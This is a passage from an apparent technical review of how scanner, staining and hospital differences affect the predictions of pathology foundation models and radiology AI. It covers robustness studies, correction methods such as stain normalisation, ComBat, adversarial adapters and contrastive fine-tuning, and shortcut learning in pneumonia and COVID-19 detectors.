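Thiringer and colleagues then tested what this means for predictions. They trained attention-based aggregators on breast cancer slides from TCGA, the public archive, and tested them on all five sets of scans. Three tasks were to predict whether a tumour carries each of three receptors that guide treatment: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and the growth-factor receptor HER2. The other two were to separate tumour grade 1 from grade 3 and to separate all three grades. For each model and task, they trained ten aggregators on different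 random splits of the data.

AUC varied little. The transformer models, which include nearly all the recent ones, had overlapping 95% intervals, while the two purely convolutional networks did clearly worse. But the Ocus20 scanner lowered the AUC for tumour grade with most models, so AUC reflected some of the scanner's effect. The models with the most stable embeddings, CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini, did not have the highest AUCs.

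The decisions varied more. Thiringer and colleagues treated the five scanners as five raters of the same slides and calculated Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of scanner pairs that lead to the same decision, averaged over slides, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

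For a yes-or-no task, kappa can be converted into the probability that a slide with a positive result on one scanner is also positive on another. If a share $p$ of all decisions is positive, that probability is $p + \kappa(1-p)$. In this dataset 8.8% of patients were HER2-positive. If the model gives the same share of positive results, a kappa of 0.4 makes the probability 0.45, so more than half of the positive results would turn negative on another scanner. With a kappa of 0.85, the probability is at least 0.85.

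A model's predictions can agree closely and still be inaccurate. The ResNet's HER2 predictions agreed fairly well with one another, although its AUC was low. Thiringer and colleagues suggest that this is chance agreement, because a model that nearly always predicts the common class will rarely change its prediction. Chance can't be the full explanation, since kappa already subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

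### A perfect AUC with changed decisions

As the ten-slide example showed, a scanner can lower a model's sensitivity without changing its AUC. A smaller hypothetical example shows which other measures would detect the drop. A model scores four cancers and four benign cases on one scanner, and a second scanner lowers every score by 0.15.

| Case | Score, first scanner | Score, second scanner |
|---|---|---|
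| Cancer 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Cancer 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Cancer 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Cancer 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Four benign cases | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.20 |

On both scanners every cancer scores higher than every benign case, so the AUC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 sensitivity falls from 4 of 4 to 2 of 4. The AUC is still 1 when the two sets of scans are pooled, because the lowest cancer score is 0.40 and the highest benign score is 0.35. Fleiss' kappa does reveal the problem. Two of the eight cases change class, which gives a kappa of 0.47, close to the lowest value that Thiringer and colleagues found.

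With a threshold of 0.3 on the second scanner, the model would again detect all four cancers without a false alarm, but someone would first have to notice that the scores had shifted.

To look for such movements in their own data, Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its probability on another and fitted a smooth curve. The curve would follow the diagonal if the scanner made no difference. It followed the diagonal for the two Hamamatsu machines but departed from it systematically for most other pairs. Between a Hamamatsu and the Ocus20, H0-mini departed further than CONCHv1.5, despite its stable embeddings. They call this a calibration shift, although they compared the probabilities only with each other, not with the patients' actual results.

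They present these shifts as curves, without a summary figure. Even if scores only vary at random between scanners, slides with very high scores on one will tend to have less extreme scores on the other, making the curve flatter than the diagonal. A curve that lies entirely on one side of the diagonal is better evidence of a shift like the one in the example.

In *UWarp*, Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues (2025) took a model that predicts whether chemotherapy will eliminate a breast tumour and ran it on 50 slides from five scanning set-ups. The average difference in a slide's predicted probability was between 0.02 and 0.11, depending on which two set-ups were compared. Every average above 0.05 involved an older 3DHistech scanner. Two set-ups used the same model of Hamamatsu scanner at different resolutions but still differed by 0.03 on average, about as much as some pairs from different manufacturers.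 Predictions for individual tiles differed most where the tissue was dense with cells. If tumours are denser than the tissue around them, the scanner may matter most in the areas on which a diagnosis depends.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found similar instability in lung cancer. They scanned 323 specimens on each of six scanners and predicted mutations in the gene EGFR. For each specimen in the test set, they divided the standard deviation of the model's outputs, expressed as log-odds, by the size of their mean. The average ratio ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across five foundation models. For example, log-odds with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 have a ratio of 0.4, and one standard deviation either side of the mean corresponds to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.94. The measure exaggerates the variation in borderline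 cases, where the mean log-odds are near zero. With the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.1, the ratio would be 8, so a few such specimens can dominate the average. Changing the aggregator from a plain average of the tiles to attention lowered the ratio for H-Optimus-0 from 0.32 to 0.25.

### Sarcomas from many laboratories

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested seven models on choosing between 14 diagnoses for sarcomas, which are rare cancers of connective tissue, and tumours that resemble them. They found "encouraging robustness" in some of the models, particularly UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, a model that produces one embedding for a whole slide.

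They trained the classifiers on slides from one London hospital and tested them on other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides from many laboratories, all scanned on the same type of scanner. These are the average accuracies over the 14 diagnoses:

| Model | Same laboratory | Many laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
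| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet | 82.1% | 46.6% |

Adding 121 slides from the wider collection to the training data significantly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and the ResNet. But the two test sets contain different patients, so we can't attribute the drops entirely to staining. The wider collection came from the archive of a specialist hospital, and some of its cases may have been there because they were difficult.

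Chai and colleagues also built a controlled set of slides. They took one tumour of each type, cut 30 neighbouring sections from its block and sent one to each of 30 British hospital laboratories for routine staining. They scanned the returned slides on three scanners, which gave 1,243 images. They examined the colours and embeddings of these images but did not report diagnostic accuracy on them. Colours grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, neither UNI-v2 nor TITAN grouped the slides by laboratory. UNI-v2 split each diagnosis into three clusters, one for each scanner, but TITAN hardly did so.

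The plots also showed clear clusters for the 14 diagnoses, which Chai and colleagues take as a sign that the models capture biology. But each diagnosis came from a single patient's block, so the clusters could equally reflect differences between the 14 patients. The plots do support the conclusion that differences between these tumours were larger than differences between laboratories.

In a separate scanner test, the researchers trained three classifiers per model, each on images of the same slides from a different scanner. They then tested all the classifiers on images from one scanner. TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed accurate regardless of the training scanner. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and the ResNet lost accuracy when the training and test scanners differed.

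### Why the verdicts differ

Both studies found that the second version of UNI records the scanner in its embeddings, but their conclusions differ. Chai and colleagues judged the model robust because its diagnoses were still right, whereas Thiringer and colleagues also required stable embeddings and probabilities.

The sarcoma task is also less sensitive to such changes. The classifier picks the highest of 14 scores, so its prediction stays the same if a scanner lowers all of them equally. The same drop can change the result of a receptor test with a fixed threshold. Many of the 14 tumour types also look quite different from one another, while tumour grade is a continuum on which many slides lie near a boundary.

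CONCHv1.5's results are harder to explain, because it was among the most stable models on the breast cancer slides but lost accuracy in the sarcoma scanner test. This may be because the sarcoma classifiers had only eight training cases per diagnosis, all from one scanner, while the TCGA slides came from many hospitals. A classifier trained on so little data may depend on features that change with the scanner, even if the embedding as a whole changes little.

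In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 prostate slides from Iraq on three scanners and graded them with three models. The average agreement between scanners was 0.956 for a model built specifically for prostate cancer, 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.905 for UNI. More training data may also explain this high agreement, since all three models had learned grading from 51,247 slides, compared with at most 825 in the breast cancer study.

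Those figures, however, are not comparable with Fleiss' kappa, because they are quadratically weighted kappas, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from benign to grade 5, a change of one grade counts only a twenty-fifth as much as a change from one end to the other. Most of the changes between scanners were of one grade, so this measure gives them little weight. That is reasonable if neighbouring grades lead to similar treatment, but less so if a treatment decision depends on the boundary between them.

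### Simulating measured stain changes

Restaining is slow, and it changes the cells along with the stain. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate the stain instead, using measurements from real slides. The method relies on the fact that dyes absorb light in a predictable way. If $I$ is the light recorded in a pixel and $I_0$ the light without any tissue, the optical density is

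$$-\log\frac{I}{I_0} \approx i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R,$$

where $s_H$ and $s_E$ describe the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, $i_H$ and $i_E$ are the amounts of each, and the last term collects whatever the two dyes don't explain. Doubling the amount of dye doubles the optical density, so a colour channel that let through 37% of the light now lets through 14%. The protocol has three steps:

1. Choose reference conditions from a library of measured stains. Schoenpflug and colleagues built theirs from PLISM and chose the palest and the darkest stain, and the pairs of dye colours that were most alike and most distinct.
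2. Measure the dye colours and amounts on each test slide, using ten of its tiles.
3. Replace either the amounts or the colours with those of a reference condition, leave every cell in place, and run the model on the altered tiles.

The study applied the protocol to 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in colorectal cancer, using a test set of 738 patients. On the original images, AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Across the original images and the four simulated stains, the gap between a model's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Models with higher AUCs were only slightly more stable (the correlation between AUC and the gap was −0.28). Just ten models had both an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03.

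Three hundred of the models each used one of three foundation models, and differed in their random starting points, training hospitals and other training choices. Much of the variation in stability therefore probably arises when researchers train the aggregator, so a stable foundation model does not guarantee a stable finished system.

No single stain was best or worst for every model. The dark stain gave the highest AUC for 127 of the 306 models, but it lowered the AUC of others by up to 4.4%. The largest loss, 7.8%, came from making the two dyes more alike in colour. The simulated extremes were realistic, since the unmodified test slides covered almost the same range of dye amounts and a wider range of colour differences.

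Schoenpflug and colleagues also found that, in PLISM, the difference in colour between the two dyes depended more on the staining protocol than on the scanner, while the apparent amount of dye depended slightly more on the scanner. The colours of the sarcoma slides grouped mainly by scanner, perhaps because the 30 British laboratories followed their normal routines, whereas PLISM includes some protocols chosen specifically to make the dyes more alike or more distinct.

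The simulation leaves out section thickness, focus, sharpness and image compression, so it can't replace a rescan. It also gives every slide the same target amount or colour, which removes ordinary variation between slides and may be why some models improved. Schoenpflug and colleagues also acknowledge that AUC can miss shifts in calibration, so even a model with a gap of 0.007 could give many patients a different result at a fixed threshold.

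## Methods that try to remove hospital and scanner differences

Developers can try to remove hospital and scanner differences from the image, from the embedding, from the foundation model through further training, or from each new slide as the system reads it. In every case they need to remove the effects of stain and scanner without removing signs of disease.

### Recolouring the image

Stain normalisation recolours each slide to match a reference slide. The Macenko method, one of several in the software library that *TIAToolbox as an end-to-end library for advanced tissue image analytics* describes, uses the same law of light absorption as the stain simulations of Schoenpflug and colleagues. It treats the optical densities of a slide's pixels as a product,

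$$Y \approx S\,C,$$

where the two columns of the stain matrix $S$ are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, and $C$ holds the amount of each dye in every pixel. The software then works in four steps:

1. It converts the pixels to optical density and discards the nearly transparent ones.
2. It finds the plane in three-dimensional colour space that fits the remaining pixels best. They lie close to a plane because each one mixes the same two dye colours.
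3. Within the plane, the pixels fan out between the two pure colours. The software takes directions close to the edges of the fan as the columns of $S$.
4. It solves for $C$ and builds a new image from $S_{\text{ref}}\,C$, using the reference slide's stain matrix. It usually also rescales the amounts of dye.

The simpler Reinhard method gives each colour channel the same mean and standard deviation as in the reference slide, which can weaken signs of disease. A slide full of tumour has more nuclei than a healthy one, so it is bluer, and matching the averages makes it paler.

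Colour accounts for only part of the difference between hospitals' images. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UNI embeddings of breast cancer images to predict which of 13 hospitals had supplied each image. Their accuracy was 67.5% on the original images and still 50.0% after stain normalisation. For colon cancer images from nine hospitals, normalisation did not lower the accuracy with Virchow (53.7% before, 54.9% after).

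Normalisation doesn't reliably improve diagnosis either. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish two types of lung cancer or two types of kidney cancer, using data from some hospitals for training and others for testing. With UNI embeddings of single tiles, the Macenko method raised balanced accuracy from 93.3% to 95.2% for kidney cancer but lowered it from 78.8% to 76.2% for lung cancer. Across all their experiments with the Macenko and Reinhard methods, normalisation lowered the average in 14 of 20 comparisons.

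Colour augmentation instead recolours the training images at random, so that the network sees similar tissue in many colours and learns not to depend on any of them. This requires training the network that reads the images, but Schoenpflug and colleagues point out that most users now take a ready-made foundation model. One compromise is to train a small add-on to the foundation model on strongly altered images. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, found that this left fewer traces of the source dataset in the features, but concluded only that the features "may" be more robust.

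### Shifting and scaling the embeddings

ComBat, the correction from genetics, works on the embeddings. For one number in the embedding of slide $j$ from hospital $i$, it assumes

$$h_{ij} = \alpha + \beta x_{ij} + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall average, $x_{ij}$ is any information about the patient that the correction should preserve, such as the diagnosis, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the slide's remaining variation. The hospital adds a shift $\gamma_i$ and multiplies the remaining variation by $\delta_i$. ComBat estimates both, pulling uncertain estimates towards values typical of the whole embedding, and then returns $\alpha + \beta x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$.

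If nobody supplies the diagnosis, the shift includes any difference between the hospitals' patients. In the earlier training set, 90% of hospital A's slides and 10% of hospital B's are malignant. If one number in the embedding is 1 for malignant tissue and 0 for benign tissue, and A's scanner adds 0.5 to it, that number averages 1.4 at hospital A and 0.1 at hospital B.

| Slides | Number | Original value | After subtracting the hospital's average |
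|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, malignant | 90 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Hospital A, benign | 10 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Hospital B, malignant | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Hospital B, benign | 90 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The averages differ by 1.3, of which the scanner accounts for 0.5 and the patients for 0.8. Subtracting the averages removes both parts. The two large groups, A's malignant slides and B's benign ones, would be 1 apart on a single scanner, but after the subtraction they are only 0.2 apart. With ordinary variation between slides, many of them would overlap.

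Over all 200 slides, the average difference between malignant and benign is now 0.36 instead of 1. With two hospitals and two classes, the share of the difference that remains is always $1 - V^2$, where $V$ is the association between hospital and diagnosis (0.8 here). If each hospital supplies only one class, $V$ is 1 and none of the difference remains. In the slides that Carretero and colleagues collected, $V$ was 0.07 or less, so more than 99% would remain. However, they raised $V$ as high as 1 in training, which may partly explain why ComBat lowered their summary score in 34 of 48 configurations.

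Supplying the diagnosis solves the problem in this example. The difference between the hospitals is 0.5 for both malignant and benign slides, so the scanner's effect must be 0.5. However, this estimate depends heavily on the ten benign slides from A and the ten malignant slides from B. A new hospital may have no diagnosed slides to compare.

Vardi and colleagues fine-tune the foundation model so that tiles of each cancer type have similar embeddings at both hospitals. Because diagnoses are missing at the new hospital, they use the classifier's own predictions as labels there. For UNI on lung cancer, balanced accuracy at the new hospital rose from 78.8% to 84.9%. Across both models and both cancers, it rose for 93% of hospital pairs. The comparison was with a linear classifier on unchanged embeddings, so some of the gain may come simply from fine-tuning on labelled tiles.

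In those tests, both hospitals had equal numbers of each cancer type. When the new hospital had a 70/30 mix, the gain for UNI on lung cancer fell from 6.0 percentage points to 1.7, although the test set was also different. Wrong guesses by the classifier are a likely cause. If it recognises 79% of each type, 79% of its guesses for either type are correct when the two types are equally common. With a 70/30 mix, only 62% of its guesses for the less common type are correct, so the method aligns many tiles with the wrong cancer type.

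### Training against a hospital classifier

Adversarial removal trains a small network, the adapter, to produce embeddings that reveal the diagnosis but not the hospital. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, places the adapter $A$ after an unchanged foundation model and adds a disease classifier $C_y$ and a hospital classifier $C_d$. Training pursues

$$\min_{A,\,C_y}\;\max_{C_d}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}}(A, C_y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hospital}}(A, C_d).$$

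The hospital classifier learns to identify the hospital from the embeddings, while the adapter changes the embeddings to make this harder. Gradient reversal trains the adapter to do so by flipping the sign of the hospital classifier's training signal before it reaches the adapter. The weight $\lambda$, here 0.5, sets how much hiding the hospital counts relative to predicting the diagnosis.

Zhang tested the method on 80 breast cancer slides, 20 from each of four hospitals. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51 for UNI2-h, which is close to guessing, but only from 0.99 to 0.76 for Phikon-v2. The AUC for distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer fell by 0.01 or 0.02 for eight of the 11 models and was unchanged for the other three.

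These small losses don't show that the method is safe. Zhang balanced the hospitals and cancer types, so the hospital signal contained little disease information to lose. Zhang also kept only tiles that CONCH had classified correctly with high confidence, which made the diagnosis easy. All four hospitals supplied training slides. A later paper, Zhang (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, reports that the method maintains or improves disease classification, particularly on data from outside the training set.

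Removing all hospital information would greatly reduce accuracy at hospitals A and B. If an embedding contains nothing about the hospital, any classifier that uses it must label the same share of slides malignant at both. Suppose that share is 50%. Since 90% of slides are malignant at A and 10% at B, at least 40% of the slides at each hospital get the wrong label. Accuracy can't exceed 60%, and no other share would raise this limit.

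### Fine-tuning on matched scans

Rescanning the same slide avoids this problem because the tissue, and therefore the disease, is identical in both images. ScanGen, the method of Carloni and colleagues, uses such pairs to train a small network $g$ between the foundation model and the aggregator. With $x_m^{s}$ for the embedding of specimen $m$ on scanner $s$, $n$ for another specimen and $d$ for cosine distance, its loss is

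$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\, d\big(g(x_m^{s_1}),\, g(x_m^{s_2})\big)^2 + \alpha\, \max\!\big(0,\; r - d(g(x_m^{s_1}),\, g(x_n^{s_1}))\big)^2 .$$

The first term pulls together the embeddings of two scans of the same specimen. The second pushes apart the embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner until they are at least $r$ apart. Without the second term, the network could make the first term zero by giving every slide the same embedding. Carloni and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary loss for predicting EGFR mutations.

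They trained the mutation predictor on 1,144 public slides and used 54 of their 323 rescanned lung cancer specimens for the scanner loss. On 224 test specimens, variation between scanners fell for all five foundation models, by 8% (Prov-GigaPath) to 69% (Phikon). AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.034. Pairing dissimilar scanners in training helped most, while pairing two similar Leica models often gave the worst results.

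ScanGen's results are therefore evidence that predictions became more consistent, not just embeddings. But the measure of variation is relative to the size of the mean log-odds, so it also falls if training moves all the log-odds away from zero. Carloni and colleagues report averages over specimens, but not results for the worst scanner or the number of patients whose classification changed. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports gains in both robustness and accuracy from a similar approach, tested with eight foundation models on 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients.

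*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, from November 2026, presents SPECTRA, which changes the foundation model itself. It adds small trainable matrices amounting to less than 5% of the model's parameters and trains them on the restained and rescanned tissue in PLISM. Each training step takes 900 places in the tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. For the tile at place $i$ under the first combination, the model has to find its counterpart among all 900 tiles under the second. In simplified form, the loss is

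$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between tile $i$ under the first combination and tile $j$ under the second, and $\tau$ is 0.07. If the right tile has a similarity of 0.8 and all the others have 0.6, it gets a probability of only 2%, and the loss is 3.96. If the others drop to 0.2, the probability is 85% and the loss is 0.16. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising either doesn't help.

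In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models to resist stain and scanner changes, but did not disclose their training method. Five models appear in both their study and the SPECTRA study. The table gives each model's average PathoROB index and average score on slide-level tasks. The slide-level score for SPECTRA is the average AUC over 38 tasks. For Filiot and colleagues, it is an average percentage over 63 tasks that use a mixture of measures.

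| Model | Index before | Index after SPECTRA | Index after Filiot and colleagues | Slide AUC, SPECTRA | Slide score, Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.649 → 0.687 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.664 → 0.690 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.675 → 0.698 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.673 → 0.690 | 54.4 → 56.8 |
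| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.679 → 0.688 | 55.4 → 56.8 |

The index gains for SPECTRA are somewhat inflated because its developers used the index to decide when to stop training. The slide-level scores are better evidence, since they did not influence that choice. They rose for every model in both studies, but much less than the index did.

These averages also hide poor results for some models. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, yet AUC for predicting HER2 status in one breast cancer dataset fell for five of their ten models. For Phikon, the index on the Camelyon lymph-node tiles rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so the model's features still reflected the hospital more than the tissue. Calibration got worse for four of seven models after SPECTRA.

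SPECTRA also lowered scores on TCGA-uniform, a set of tiles from the public TCGA archive, in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. Its developers can't tell whether the models lost a shortcut or useful biology. A shortcut is plausible because each site code in TCGA belongs to one combination of institution and cancer type, so traces of the site can help identify the cancer. Testing the models on slides of the same cancers from outside the archive could help show which they lost. If the fine-tuned models do as well there as the originals, they probably lost only the shortcut.

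Training on matched images reduces the risk of removing biological information but doesn't eliminate that risk. The differently stained sections in PLISM are neighbouring slices of tissue that contain different cells, so training may make the model ignore real differences between them. It may also make the model less likely to use fine detail that only the sharper of two scanners records.

### Correcting a slide from its own tissue

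Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, leave the foundation model unchanged and correct each slide when the system reads it. Their method, SlideRuler, needs rescanned slides for training but only one scan of a new slide:

1. It uses the training rescans to find the directions $U$ in which embeddings change most between scanners.
2. For the region to be corrected, it takes the other regions of the same slide as controls. It matches each control to similar tissue from a reference scanner, ignoring the directions in $U$, and measures how far the two differ along those directions. The median of these differences is $a$.
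3. It predicts the region's own shift as a blend of $a$ and a linear function of $a$ learned from the rescans, and subtracts the prediction $\hat{e}$ from the embedding $z$:

$$z^* = z - U\hat{e}, \qquad \hat{e} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,(Ra + b).$$

SlideRuler was tested with two small pathology models on 48 slides, each with ten regions scanned on five machines. It reduced the average distance to the same region on the reference scanner by 16.3% to 38.5%. Replacing the same-slide controls with regions from another slide on the same scanner showed that only 6.3% to 8.9% of this improvement depended on having controls from the same slide.

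For one of the models, Prost40M, a simpler correction that used a single linear map for all slides brought embeddings closer on average than SlideRuler did. But on scanners absent from training, it made 19.6% of regions clearly worse, compared with 3.1% for SlideRuler, so choosing by average distance alone would favour the method that harms more regions.

Another possible weakness is that the controls contain tumour when tumour fills the slide, so their difference from the reference tissue may partly reflect disease. Hou and Huang therefore propose using benign glands and connective tissue as controls in prostate biopsies. Even with 2,048 fields sampled per scan, only 58 of 105 scans had enough of both. At most six patients met all the requirements for training, fewer than the minimum of ten they had set, so they did not test cancer grading on real slides, and their improvements in grading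 come only from synthetic data.

### Evidence on the worst cases

In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) report results for the worst centre as well as the average. They trained a network to give similar results for two differently coloured copies of each image, and compared it with nine other methods on five simulated centres that differed only in stain. Their method had the highest average AUC, 0.906, and the best worst-centre result, although its average lead over the strongest alternatives could be due to chance. When they tested every method on 150 patients from other institutions, with images at a different magnification, none did better than chance, including their own. They attribute the failure mainly to the scale of the images, which stain correction does not change.

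Methods should be tested separately for cases where hospital and disease are linked in the training data. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers for two types of sarcoma on slides from hospitals that each supplied only one type, then reversed the pairing in the test set. Accuracy with UNI was 22%, compared with 94% when the hospitals supplied both types. The experiments on SPECTRA, ScanGen, SlideRuler and the ten models of Filiot and colleagues did not include this reversal, so it is unclear how well these methods protect a classifier trained on strongly biased data.

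There is also little evidence on how these methods affect individual decisions. A suitable test would use rescanned slides, like the 384 from Thiringer and colleagues, keep the decision threshold fixed, and count how many patients' results differ between scanners, both before and after the correction. It would also have to compare the results with the true diagnoses, because a correction that removes signs of disease can make predictions agree across scanners but become less accurate.

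## Hospital and equipment differences in radiology

Radiology images have no stain, but they too have a site signature that a model can use as a shortcut. For example, staff add a marker to show the patient's left or right side, and its style differs between hospitals. The signature can also reflect how ill a patient is. Patients who can stand usually have a chest radiograph on a fixed machine, with the X-rays passing from back to front. For patients too ill to leave their beds, staff bring a portable machine and usually take the image from front to back, which makes the heart look larger.

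CT scans differ in dose, slice thickness, reconstruction kernel and the delay between injecting a contrast agent and scanning. MRI scans differ in magnetic field strength, commonly 1.5 or 3 tesla, and in the sequence of radio pulses that determines which tissues look bright. Brightness in ordinary MRI has no fixed unit, so the same tissue can have different values on two scanners.

Even two machines of the same model can produce different images. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British mammography (breast X-ray) machines. The machines came in seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and no two units used the same image processing. On Siemens machines, the dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting, and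 only 32% of the machines used the standard. The audit took these settings from images of a test object, so it measures how much the machines differ but not how much an AI model's results would change.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined how such differences affect a model, using 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

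A convolutional network identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. The left-right markers helped, but the network could identify the source without them. In 100 NIH images divided into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Training on images from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network distinguished portable radiographs taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air white instead of black. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards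 (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognising the machine would help a model predict the disease.

### A pooled AUC above the AUC at every hospital

Zech and colleagues then trained networks to detect pneumonia and calculated these AUCs:

| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
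| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In every row, the pooled AUC is higher than the AUC at either of the two hospitals. The earlier formula for AUC as a sum over pairs explains why. The accuracies in the study imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test images and 1.2% of the NIH ones were positive. About three quarters of all pairs therefore match images from different hospitals, nearly always a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. For the network trained on both hospitals,

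$$0.931 \approx 0.182 \times 0.805 + 0.063 \times 0.733 + 0.755 \times 0.978 .$$

The first two terms cover the pairs within Mount Sinai and within the NIH. The third covers the pairs between hospitals, and its AUC of 0.978 follows from the other numbers. The network ranked almost all of the between-hospital pairs correctly but was much less accurate within either hospital. A score that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate had a pooled AUC of 0.861.

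A network can have a high pooled AUC without having learned the difference in disease frequency between hospitals. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images couldn't have learned it, yet its pooled AUC was also higher than its AUC at either hospital. It only needed to give Mount Sinai images higher scores on average, and it could have done so because the patients there were sicker.

Pooling also exaggerates how badly the jointly trained network did in Indiana. Zech and colleagues compare its AUC of 0.815 there with the pooled 0.931 and conclude that it performed significantly worse on outside data. But 0.815 is slightly higher than its AUC at either training hospital. (It is also imprecise, with an interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia.)

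Comparing models trained at different hospitals on the same test images is a fairer test of whether a model transfers. On Mount Sinai images, the network trained at the NIH had an AUC 0.107 lower than the one trained at Mount Sinai. On NIH images, the Mount Sinai network's AUC was only 0.033 lower than the NIH network's. The Mount Sinai network's drop from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images therefore overstates how poorly it transferred, because even the NIH network reached only 0.750 on NIH images.

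The researchers tested the effect of disease frequency directly by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Pooled AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
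| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, ranking patients by hospital alone gives a pooled AUC of 0.76, higher than the balanced network's. The Indiana results are more informative because they come from a single source. All four imbalanced networks did worse there than the balanced one, as they would if they relied on a shortcut, but the evidence is not conclusive. The intervals are wide and overlap, and the most imbalanced sets contained only ten pneumonia patients from one of the hospitals, so those networks also saw less varied disease.

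### COVID-19 detectors

The imbalance is greatest when one source supplies all the positive images and another all the negative ones. Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on such data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup with positive images from an online collection, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and negative images mostly from the NIH. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from a Spanish region. A network trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset. In the Spanish data, 58% of images in the positive collection were taken front-to-back, compared with 5% in the negative one.

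The researchers also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The predicted probability was still about 99%, so the marker was only one of several cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later reported that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

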